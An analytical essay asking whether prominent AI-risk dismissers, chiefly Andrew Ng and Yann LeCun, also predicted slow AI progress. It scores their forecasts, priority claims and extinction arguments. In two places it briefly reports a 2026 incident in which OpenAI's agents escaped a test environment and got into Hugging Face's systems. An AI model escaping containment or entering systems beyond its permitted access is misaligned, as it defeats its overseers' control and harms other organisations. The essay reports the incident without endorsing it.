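# Did People Who Dismissed AI Risk Also Predict Slow AI Progress?

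## Two separate questions: how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is

Risk thinkers are people who argue publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. They disagree about when to expect human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some expect it within a few years, and others have put it decades away. Several well-known AI researchers have responded with risk dismissal, the claim that advanced AI poses no serious danger, or none that deserves work now. AI then improved faster than most computer scientists had expected, and many observers concluded that the risk thinkers had been right and their critics wrong.

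How fast AI improves and how dangerous it is are separate questions, and someone who denied the danger may never have forecast slow progress. This is a problem for the track-record argument, according to which risk thinkers deserve trust about AI's dangers because they foresaw its progress better than other people did.

### Matthews's change of mind

The strongest recent version of the argument comes from a former critic. In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended a conference at Google's campus in Mountain View on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. He had expected to hear about malaria nets and farm animals, but much of the talk was about AI. He wrote an article about the event, which NextBillion excerpted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). In *The AI people have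 been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

Matthews now recalls that in 2015 he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist would distract a movement able to help the world's poorest people. Replies from the time give more detail. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted a passage in which Matthews doubted that anyone could tell whether an AI-risk charity cut the odds of doom by a minuscule fraction or a vastly smaller one. *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed his other complaints. He thought the research might speed up the technology that worried the researchers, and he found it suspicious that computer scientists had concluded that computer science would save the world. He also spent a paragraph asking whether AI was possible, whether intelligence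 alone would let a machine dominate people, whether AI might work as just a tool, and how anyone would define friendliness in a machine.

Of these points, only the doubt about whether AI was possible concerns the speed of progress, and it seems to have come without a date. The others concern danger or the best use of charitable money. The reply did not depend on fast progress either. It assumed that the median AI researcher saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050, and argued that "within decades" was soon enough to worry about.

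Matthews's concession is broader than his original article. He credits the people he met in 2015 with being open to the idea that AI could matter enormously, would probably improve quite quickly, and might reorder social, political and economic life. He says he dismissed these ideas too easily, partly because mainstream institutions seemed unworried and partly because he distrusted anything that resembled futurism. His error, he writes, "was not failing to adopt the exact assessment of AI's dangers" that those people held, since they did not agree with one another then and do not now. Citing the essay as an admission that the extinction warnings were correct overstates what he conceded.

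Matthews cites three forecasters as evidence of foresight. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, made predictions for 2025 at the end of 2024. Matthews calls these very accurate, except for their estimates of AI companies' revenue, which were much too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in his 2024 report *Situational Awareness* that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews says the actual figure is on track to reach $650–700 billion. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation he says went badly wrong.

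The outcomes Matthews reports are about AI's progress and the money behind it, not about harm. He argues only that they are a reason to listen to this community. He calls his new trust in it a blunt heuristic, and he still does not expect economic growth of 30% a year or AI-directed robot factories in the desert.

He also discloses that he works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and funds AI safety research. The field was tiny when he wrote his first article. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organisations working in the field, at about $1 million each. His employer's interest is a reason to check the scoring, though it does not make his argument wrong.

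### What the argument needs

The track-record argument is that risk thinkers forecast AI progress more accurately than the people who dismissed the danger, so they are probably better judges of the danger too.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, objects to a similar inference. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he grants that people who predicted very fast improvement "have clearly been correct", but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. He is disputing the claim that AI will transform the world, which is separate from whether AI is dangerous, since a technology could transform the economy without threatening anyone's life. His point still applies to danger. A forecaster who foresaw how well AI would write code in 2026 has shown skill at one kind of question, but may not be able to predict what a much more capable system would do to people.

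Other writers reject the comparison itself. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the essayist Casey Mock, who says the risk community's forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong". But much of Mock's complaint is about misreading politics and how governments behave, which is compatible with having read the technology well. The technologist Ramez Naam makes a narrower and better-evidenced challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares influential forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Naam finds that the length of real research task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario *AI 2027* had projected. He still calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases. "AI progress" covers many questions, and someone who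 forecasts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about how well AI does office work.

### Four positions

If speed and danger are separate, people should turn up in all four combinations of answers. They do.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Daniel Kokotajlo: runaway AI progress will begin in 2027, and the prospect is frightening. | Jerry Kaplan: human-level AI may already be here, and the extinction risk is made up. |
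| **Slow** | Gary Marcus: AI will do less in the near term than the alarmed believe, but the leading companies' thinking is dangerous. | David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan: human-level AI is not imminent, and the prophets of doom were wrong. |

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of *AI 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects his remark with similar ones by other risk thinkers, and notes that most of that community still puts the extreme dangers a few years away rather than a few months. One of the quotations, from Cotra, addresses both questions. She says that some evidence, read naively, points to extreme superintelligence within a year, and that if AI goes through such a feedback loop, the resulting systems could easily overpower human civilisation. The evidence in the news that month concerned only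 her first claim. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR had reported that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot properly judge even the claim about speed.

Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, is the clearest example of the opposite combination of views to Marcus's. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview Mounk published, Kaplan compares the chance of extinction by AI to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. He accepts that AI products can do a lot of damage, but he denies that they have independent goals. He blames a badly designed test for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. None of these views depends on AI being weak or slow to improve,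 so even a steep rise in capability next year would not by itself count against him.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was responding to a warning from Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found the account of two leading laboratories disconcerting and plausible. The computer scientist Cal Newport holds a similar view. The title of his essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, combines disbelief in the technology with concern about its pursuit. Newport worries about collateral damage from a small group of companies, which is a weaker sense of "dangerous" than Kokotajlo's, and the grid doesn't capture that difference.

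After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted Sacks and Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, in MIT Technology Review (also published in Slovene as *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*). Sacks said that the predictions of doom had been wrong. Krishnan said that the idea of imminent human-level AI was a harmful distraction and had now been proven wrong. This reasoning uses a supposed error about speed to refute claims about danger. It is the track-record argument in reverse, and it is no stronger, because AI that arrives late can still be dangerous.

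### Five kinds of statement

The two questions are easy to mix up in short quotations, because a single remark about AI can contain several claims. The example sentences in this table are invented.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker claims | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast | A particular ability will or will not appear by some date. | "No robot will cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen before 2035." | A robot does so in 2031. |
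| Arrival forecast | Human-level AI will come at a stated or implied date. | "Machines will match us at nearly everything around 2070." | They do so decades earlier or later. |
| Method claim | One technique cannot reach a goal. | "Larger language models will never amount to human-level AI." | That same technique reaches the goal. |
| Priority claim | It is too early to work on a problem, whatever its eventual size. | "Safety research can wait until we know what these machines look like." | The problem arrives and the missing early work would have helped. |
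| Risk dismissal | Advanced AI poses no serious danger, or none that deserves work now. | "However clever the machines get, they will threaten nobody." | Serious harm, or good evidence that it is coming. |

A slow-progress forecast is a capability or arrival forecast whose date is late or "never." Rapid improvement can refute such a forecast directly. It refutes a method claim only if the technique in question produced the improvement and reached the stated goal, because a method claim leaves open how soon another technique might succeed.

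Priority claims about AI danger, such as "it's too early to worry about this," are a mild form of risk dismissal and are harder to score. "Too early" usually suggests that the speaker expects plenty of time, but often doesn't indicate how much. The speaker might think the problem is fifty years away, or that it is ten years away but impossible to study before the relevant machines exist. Scoring the remark as a failed forecast of AI's arrival means supplying a date that the speaker did not give.

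### Where the scoring may go wrong

Because AI has improved quickly, a scorer may wrongly count a denial of danger as a failed forecast of slow progress, and a warning of danger as a successful forecast of fast progress. Both mistakes increase the risk thinkers' apparent forecasting edge, the difference in accuracy between two groups on the same questions.

Alexander's exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker shows how naturally denials of danger and doubts about progress go together, and that linking them is sometimes fair. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* answers Pinker's arguments against AI doom partly by recalling his earlier doubts about progress. In 2023, for example, Pinker pointed out that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". That was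 a capability forecast, though a vague one, and Alexander can fairly hold it against him. It also bears on the danger, because Pinker based both views on the premise that intelligence is not a single quantity that can simply be extrapolated upwards.

Rapid progress does not refute another of Pinker's arguments, that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he has admitted underestimating how capable language models would become but still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction. A fair score would count him wrong on capability and leave the extinction question open.

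The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone who warned about AI also predicted fast progress, and Cotra's record shows why. Her 2020 report, Bio Anchors, estimated when human-level AI would arrive from how much computing power it might need and how quickly developers were gaining access to that much. She took a weighted average of five guesses about the requirement, which gave a forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with anticipating the current boom but judges its headline date about twenty years too late. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040. Her best-known arrival forecast now looks too slow, although her later short-range predictions did well.

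Some commentary treats the two questions as one. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj replies to Matthews by asking whether being right helped the risk community build the thing it feared, and treats being "right about AI" as a single achievement. Matthews also combines the two questions when he describes the people he now trusts as "predicting transformative AI and associated dangers". Events have partly tested the prediction of transformative AI but have mostly not tested the predicted dangers.

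The famous dismissals may still have included bad forecasts. Someone who is unworried because they think human-level AI is centuries away has predicted slow progress and should be judged on that prediction. The test is whether they would still dismiss the risk if they expected human-level AI sooner. Kaplan clearly would. For the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, the answer depends on what else he said at the time.

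## Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015 Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company. He had taught AI at Stanford and founded Google Brain, Google's team for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A reporter from the news site Fusion asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI could wipe out humanity. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* contains the full interview, and Siegel (2015) linked to it under the same title on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February.

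The reporter asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. He replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He said translation systems had already been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. The reporter wrote in the article that this did not answer the question.

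Ng then said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, once people had colonised Mars, overpopulation might be a pressing issue there and colonists might be dying of pollution, but working on it in 2015 would not be productive. He said that AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", then added "I don't know". That was too far away, he said, for him to know how to work on it productively.

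This is a claim about priorities, and it depends on a forecast of when evil AI might arrive. Ng does not deny that evil AI could be a catastrophe, since the colonists in his comparison are dying. He thinks the problem is too distant to work on usefully. He gives a very wide range for how far away it is and admits that he doesn't know. Someone who reasons this way should start to worry if the expected date moves closer. Ng also told the reporter that he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to software that turns evil, which is a claim about existing methods and doesn't include a date.

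Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk thinkers write, noticed at the time that the interview mixed several issues. In the discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter separated three questions: how soon advanced AI would come, whether it would resemble a Hollywood villain, and whether high intelligence in a machine could be combined with any goal. Ng had rejected the early dates and the villain. The commenter had not read enough of Ng to know his view on goals, and pointed out that Ng's main objection, that he could see no fruitful problem to work on, was a separate issue.

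The best reply to Ng's priority claim comes from the same discussion. A commenter said the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had broad uncertainty about dates, and that this uncertainty was a reason not to be confident of having enough time. On this view, "I don't know" weakens Ng's case, because if he could not say when the problem would arrive, he had little basis for ruling out the next few decades.

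### How the remark got shorter

The best-known version came a year later. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng told the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He admitted that robots might someday be intelligent enough to threaten people. He didn't object to others setting up committees to study the question, but he didn't want to sit on one.

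Someone who reads only that sentence won't see the hundreds of years or the "I don't know", and can easily miss the word "today", the only sign that timing matters. The remark then sounds like a flat denial that AI could ever be dangerous.

Ng also made the Mars comparison on the question-and-answer site Quora during his Baidu years. *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* compares worrying about "evil superintelligence" to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and adds that people haven't even landed there yet. Ng dismisses the risk more strongly here than he did in the interview. He sees no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity", doesn't limit that claim to current software, and complains that policymakers are spending resources on a phantom. He also declines to forecast a breakthrough, writing that everyone in the field hopes for one but nobody can predict when it will come.

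By November 2017, a longer version of Ng's sentence had appeared. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes him as adding that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". This makes the remark, loosely, a forecast again, though without a number. The paper contrasts it with an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The remark is a poor answer to that letter, because a weapon that picks its own targets can kill people without being evil, sentient or as intelligent as a person.

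Ng's figure of hundreds or thousands of years also refers to different things in different sources. In the Fusion interview, it refers to AI turning evil. Lynch (2017), writing for Stanford's business school in March of that year, quotes him as seeing "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" and paraphrases him as saying that, if it does, it might take hundreds or thousands of years. In a January 2019 interview for Stanford News, *Stanford's Robot Makers*, Ng himself said that it might be hundreds or thousands of years before AI had general intelligence, and that nobody could see a clear way to get there.

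These are separate predictions, because a machine could match people at every intellectual task without feeling anything, and it could do great harm without either ability. But Ng seems to have treated them as one. A Samsung Catalyst summary of one of his talks treats "artificial general intelligence (AGI) or sentient AI" as a single type of AI, too far away to be worth worrying about yet. In 2015, he also made the Mars comparison straight after commenting on human-level AI. It is reasonable to interpret the 2015 remark as implying the 2019 forecast, but the 2019 statement is a better basis for scoring Ng on the arrival of human-level AI because he made the forecast explicitly there.

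### What he expected AI to do

Despite his Mars remark, Ng was optimistic about the technology. According to a TIME profile, he sent Google's leadership a proposal in 2010 to train neural networks on vast amounts of data with large amounts of computing power, and suggested that this could lead to AGI. Google accepted the proposal, which led to Google Brain. "I was actually quite bullish about AGI, even back then," he told the magazine in 2023. He said this after the approach had succeeded, but the proposal was unusual for its time. It was also his best forecast, since neural networks, data and computing power are still the main ingredients of the leading AI systems.

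When Ng wrote his Quora answer, most of the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people label each example for the machine. He said he was excited about unsupervised learning because far more data is available when nobody has to label it. This was another good judgement, as language models later did most of their learning from unlabelled text.

The Fusion interview includes two predictions that people rarely quote. Ng expected machines to produce novel moves or conclusions that nobody could explain and that would look like "sparks of brilliance". About a year later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with moves that baffled expert commentators. Ng also said that computers would eventually be capable of creativity, though he thought this might take hundreds of years. Within eight years, people were using AI to write stories and make pictures.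 Those who reserve the word "creative" for something deeper can still call the question open, but on an ordinary reading he was right that computers would become creative and greatly overestimated how long it would take.

### The one-second rule

Ng's best-known forecast of AI capabilities appeared in Harvard Business Review on 9 November 2016. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, he gave executives the rule of thumb that AI could probably automate any mental task most people can do with under a second of thought, "either now or in the near future".

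He reasoned that almost all recent progress had come from systems that take an input and quickly produce a simple response. Such a system learns which response goes with which input if it has enough labelled examples. A photo tagger might need anywhere from tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures, and a speech recogniser tens of thousands of hours of audio. This kind of learning suits judgements that people make in an instant, such as his examples of spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. He warned that such tasks are often part of a larger business process, and that working out how they connect to the rest of it matters too.

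Like the Mars remark, the rule lost qualifications as it was repeated. At MIT's EmTech conference in 2017, according to *The State of Artificial Intelligence*, Ng applied it to "anything a typical person can do with less than a second of thinking". Omitting the word "mental" makes the claim much bolder, because people also do many things with their hands in under a second of thought, and robots still struggle with many of them.

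The original rule did well for recognition tasks. Tanmay Gupta, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026) that the field has become "extraordinarily good" at tasks such as marking the objects in a picture or transcribing speech. Driverless taxis, which constantly have to judge the movements of pedestrians, now carry passengers in several American cities.

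It was too optimistic about unusual cases and about context. Adji Bousso Dieng, who runs a research lab at Princeton, writes in the same issue that models do worst on the rarest examples in their data. That is a serious weakness in a security system, because the incident a guard is watching for may hardly ever happen. Abusive posts are hard to identify without context, because whether a phrase is an insult or a joke between friends can depend on who wrote it and to whom. Social media companies still use people to make many of these decisions. Gupta adds that economically useful work rarely ends with one prediction, which is close to Ng's 2016 warning.

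Ng's rule did not cover tasks that take longer than a second, and he never called it a limit on what AI could do. Anyone who read it as one would have been surprised by systems that write software, which takes people hours or days. By October 2026, Ng was describing AI as "really good at writing code".

### The warnings about jobs

Ng told Fusion that a bigger worry than evil AI was that machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. That June, on Robohub's podcast *Talking Machines* (2015), he discussed the need to prepare for the economic effects of machine learning. At Structure Data he said AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years" and suggested that governments might pay people to study while they retrained. In his 2017 Stanford talk he complained that hype about evil robots was covering up the more serious problem of job displacement.

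Someone who expected AI to stay weak is unlikely to have said this. If he meant large-scale displacement, the forecast was too early, since American unemployment fell over the following two years. But he gave no number, so even a few lost jobs would make the forecast literally true.

He now emphasises the opposite. In NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*, a report of a talk in October 2026, he says AI is "just not good enough to destroy the vast majority of jobs" and claims that it is creating more jobs than it destroys. He points to software engineers, whose job postings have risen. NDTV adds figures from the recruitment company Indeed. American postings for software developers rose by nearly 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%, and senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase. These figures are limited evidence that AI adds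 jobs across the economy.

### Extinction without a date

In 2023 Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ng responded in his newsletter with *Existential Risk?* (2023), writing that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". Because he respected some of the signatories, he promised to keep an open mind and to talk to people who disagreed with him.

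He was less conciliatory by October. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He then wrote in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that he had spoken with many of the leading people who worried about catastrophe and still saw no plausible path to extinction.

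The statement includes a worked example covering the next 100 years. Ng first supposes that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, and puts the chance at less than 1 in 1,000. He gives less than 1 in 100 for other leading systems failing to notice and stop it, and less than 1 in 100 for the rogue system gaining the means to kill everyone, for instance through nuclear weapons. Multiplying the three gives

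1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

At that rate, he notes, AI would be expected to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

Ng presents this as an illustration of a method and says some of his assumptions are debatable. The second number is the most doubtful. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated as if the earlier steps had happened. If a leading system did go rogue, the cause might well be a flaw in the way every company trains AI, and the other systems would then be likely to share it and less likely to raise the alarm. Changing that one guess from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 makes the result fifty times larger, or 1 in 200,000, which is still small.

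Ng's calculation doesn't include a date for human-level AI. He allows a century and says that gaining the means to cause extinction would be very hard "even for a future AI". In 2015 he was unworried because he thought the problem was far away. By 2023 he had an argument that didn't depend on human-level AI being far away, so he would probably still dismiss the risk of extinction if he expected it soon.

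His view of how much priority the problem deserved had also changed. In 2015 he did not know how anyone could work productively on it. Eight years later, in his Senate statement, he asked the government to fund agencies to study how AI might cause harm, including catastrophic harm, and to estimate the odds.

In the statement, Ng also argued that if AI makes software weaknesses easier to find, defenders have the advantage unless an attacker has much better AI than its target. He expected an early warning before AI let a small terrorist group build a biological weapon, because drug companies would already be using it to create many new cures quickly and cheaply. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that AI can attack real companies, but one incident is not enough to tell whether attackers or defenders have the advantage overall. His prediction about cures remains untested.

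Ng has kept his position on extinction despite the warnings of 2026. In September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he told Bloomberg TV that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (NDTV, *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*). He accepted that AI carries risks, including in cybersecurity. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) connects these remarks to Ng's 2023 testimony. Ng also explains the warnings much as he did then, as publicity meant to shape regulation.

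### From hundreds of years to "many decades"

His timeline for human-level AI has changed. He told TIME in 2023 that he saw no reason why people would not get there someday, but that "someday feels quite far". In December 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it 'Limited'* reported that he saw AGI as a distant possibility. Two months later he was more specific, telling the magazine Fast Company that the world was "closer than before, yet many decades away from an AI that matches human intelligence", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026).

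"Many decades" could mean more than a century, so it does not strictly contradict the 2019 interview. But it is a large change of emphasis for Ng, who had been talking about hundreds or thousands of years. He doesn't seem to have presented it as a correction.

Any judgment of Ng's forecast will depend on his definition of AGI, which is demanding. He told Fast Company that AGI is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive a truck or writing a PhD thesis. In his New Year letter in The Batch, he had proposed a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge designs several days of work for a computer or a skilled person with internet access, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. An AI might pass that test as a remote worker years before it could learn to drive a truck, and Ng's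 critics and defenders would then disagree about whether his forecast had failed. In the New Year letter he also said AI was on an "amazing trajectory of progress", but complained that companies claim AGI is close by loosening its definition.

Ng also told TIME in 2023 that he was "very confident" that scaling up existing transformer networks, the design behind today's language models, would not be enough to produce AGI. Besides scaling up these networks, companies have since trained them to reason at length by rewarding correct answers, and have connected them to search engines and other software. If one of these systems reaches human level, Ng can reply that it was not built by scaling alone.

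### How others classified him

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, in a sentence reproduced by Quotewise, the physicist Max Tegmark calls Ng's short Mars remark an eloquent statement of "the techno-skeptic position". Tegmark uses the term for the view that superhuman AI is so hard to build that it will take hundreds of years, which makes worrying about it now silly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who put malevolent AI at least "a few hundred years" off, fits the same description. The label accurately summarizes Ng's forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive, although the remark Tegmark quotes contains no forecast. It is misleading about the rest of Ng's views, because in the same years he was telling executives that AI would transform their industries and telling the public that it would take their jobs.

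The April 2023 blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* treats the remark as a failed prediction. ChatGPT was a few months old, and prominent researchers had just signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. The author says Ng greatly underestimated the speed and impact of AI, and wonders whether Ng didn't sign the letter because he was embarrassed by his "mis-prediction". But in the version the post quotes, Ng says a race of killer robots could arise "in the far future", and none had appeared by 2023. Of the three objections the author develops, only the one about AI's rapid improvement concerns speed. The other two, that a disaster on Earth matters more than one on Mars and that AI is hard to understand, don't show that a forecast failed.

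The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI accuses Ng of the opposite mistake. It lists his one-second rule as an incorrect prediction because, five years later, automation of such tasks was still "narrow and brittle" in most areas. It says he expected success by 2021, but Ng had written only "in the near future". The website added the deadline itself, just as the blogger treated the "far future" as if it had already passed.

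### Verdicts on his statements

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks with vast data and computing power could lead to AGI (2010) | Open | The approach has gone a very long way, but whether it reaches human level by his definition is undecided. |
| AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years (2015) | Open | He gave no test for "evil" and said he did not know the date. |
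| It is too early to work on AI turning evil (2015) | Not a forecast | It is a priority claim, and his 2023 call for funded risk studies sits badly with it. |
| Machines will make moves that look like sparks of brilliance (2015) | Held | AlphaGo did so the following year. |
| Computer creativity might take hundreds of years (2015) | Failed | AI was producing stories and pictures within eight years, though he had hedged the date. |
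| Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars (2016) | Not a forecast | Without the longer version it gives no date and names no event. |
| AI will replace jobs within a couple of years (2016) | Failed | This assumes he meant displacement on a large scale, which did not come by 2018. |
| AI can automate most mental tasks that take under a second, now or soon (2016) | Held | Recognition tasks bear it out, with important exceptions where cases are rare or context matters. |
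| General intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years (2019) | Open | It looks much too slow, and his own estimate is now "many decades". |
| Scaling up transformers alone will not reach AGI (2023) | Open | Developers have added other methods, so nobody has run a clean test. |
| AI has no plausible path to human extinction (2023) | Open | Faster progress does not refute it, and neither does the absence of a catastrophe so far confirm it. |
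| Human-level AI is many decades away (2026) | Open | The forecast is only months old. |

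## Yann LeCun on language models, human-level AI and extinction

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. Unlike them, he does not think AI threatens humanity's survival. He was chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta, for years. He has said far more than Ng about what AI can and cannot do.

LeCun has also used the same blunt phrase to dismiss several different claims. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he answered "that's complete B.S." (midian182, *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he used the phrase for claims that ten people working in secret would produce human-level AI within a few years.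 Brown University (2026) reports that he used it again in a talk there, about the belief that large language models will reach human-level intelligence. A headline with only the phrase and his name could therefore refer to the danger of AI, the timeline or the method.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, and writes by repeating that prediction. In autumn 2019, as OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was becoming popular, Marcus posted a series of its sillier answers. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus says that LeCun played these down as failures at maths by a machine that nobody had trained to do maths. Marcus replied that the real problem was that GPT-2 lacked a robust model of how events unfold over time. LeCun then accused him of fighting a "rear-guard battle" over concerns that researchers had long since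 dealt with.

More than three years later, Marcus complained that LeCun was making the same criticisms of language models without crediting him. Marcus has a stake in the dispute, so his account should be treated with some caution. LeCun could consistently think that arithmetic mistakes prove little and that bigger language models will never be enough. But if Marcus's account is right, LeCun was defending a language model in 2019, before he became a critic of them.

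He was much harsher about GPT-3, GPT-2's larger successor. The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020) quotes a Facebook post from that October in which he called it "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation, though "entertaining, and perhaps mildly useful as a creative help". He wrote that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. The planes might beat altitude records, but reaching the moon would take a completely different approach.

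LeCun's evidence was a trial by Nabla, a medical technology firm that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded. Nabla found GPT-3 useful for looking things up in long documents and for basic administration, but the model overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline, made elementary mistakes in diagnosis and gave reckless mental health advice. This was a severe test, because OpenAI had already warned against using GPT-3 in healthcare. But LeCun also had a more general objection. According to Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, he thought the model knew about the world only what was present in the statistics of text, and that this knowledge was "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality". Futurism's *Fatal Error* reports his complaint that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of such models.

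This was a fair description of GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was developed from GPT-3 with extra training on people's ratings of its answers, and huge numbers of people began using it to hold conversations and answer questions. LeCun had not said that language models would stay bad at these things, but nobody would have guessed from his post how soon they would become good at them. His comparison with aeroplanes was a claim about method, and ChatGPT's success doesn't refute it, because he had said that the planes might set records.

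LeCun had long promoted self-supervised learning, in which a machine learns by predicting missing parts of its data, as language models do. But he had spent at least ten years trying to make it work on video. He has since told Manyika that he had not expected its main success to be with language, and that he was surprised how well simple prediction worked for text.

### The object on the table

LeCun's best-known failed prediction comes from a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, it is obvious to you that the object will move too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

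Other parts of the same interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, help explain why he thought so. He believed that babies learn how the world behaves in their first months, mostly by watching it, and that this knowledge may be the basis of common sense. In his view, it is why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A driver who understands a little physics knows that turning towards a cliff edge will send the car over it, whereas a machine that learns only by trial and error must go over thousands of times to find out. LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems of the day had less common sense than a house cat, and he thought people gave "way too much importance" to language as a basis for intelligence.

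LeCun's argument about the table depends on two premises, that nobody has written the fact down and that a language model can learn only what somebody has written down. The first was doubtful, because people have written a great deal about cups on trains and plates on trays. The second was wrong, because a model can combine many sentences about things resting on other things and apply the pattern to a new case. Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could easily reason about physical interactions of the kind LeCun had ruled out. Current chatbots can usually add that a sharp enough jerk may leave the object behind, a condition LeCun left out.

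Someone defending the forecast might object that GPT-4 could also handle images, so it was not a clean test of learning from text. They might add that a later model could have read the answer in the interview transcript, but learning it from even one line there would contradict LeCun's claim that text could never teach a machine this fact.

LeCun could better defend his wider view by arguing that a right answer does not show that the machine has a model of the physical world, because the machine may have retrieved something similar from its training. He made the general case to Manyika without mentioning the table. He said that developers can train a model on common questions but the uncommon ones are endless, and that a system that seemed amazingly smart can look "totally stupid" when someone asks about a basic idea in an unfamiliar form.

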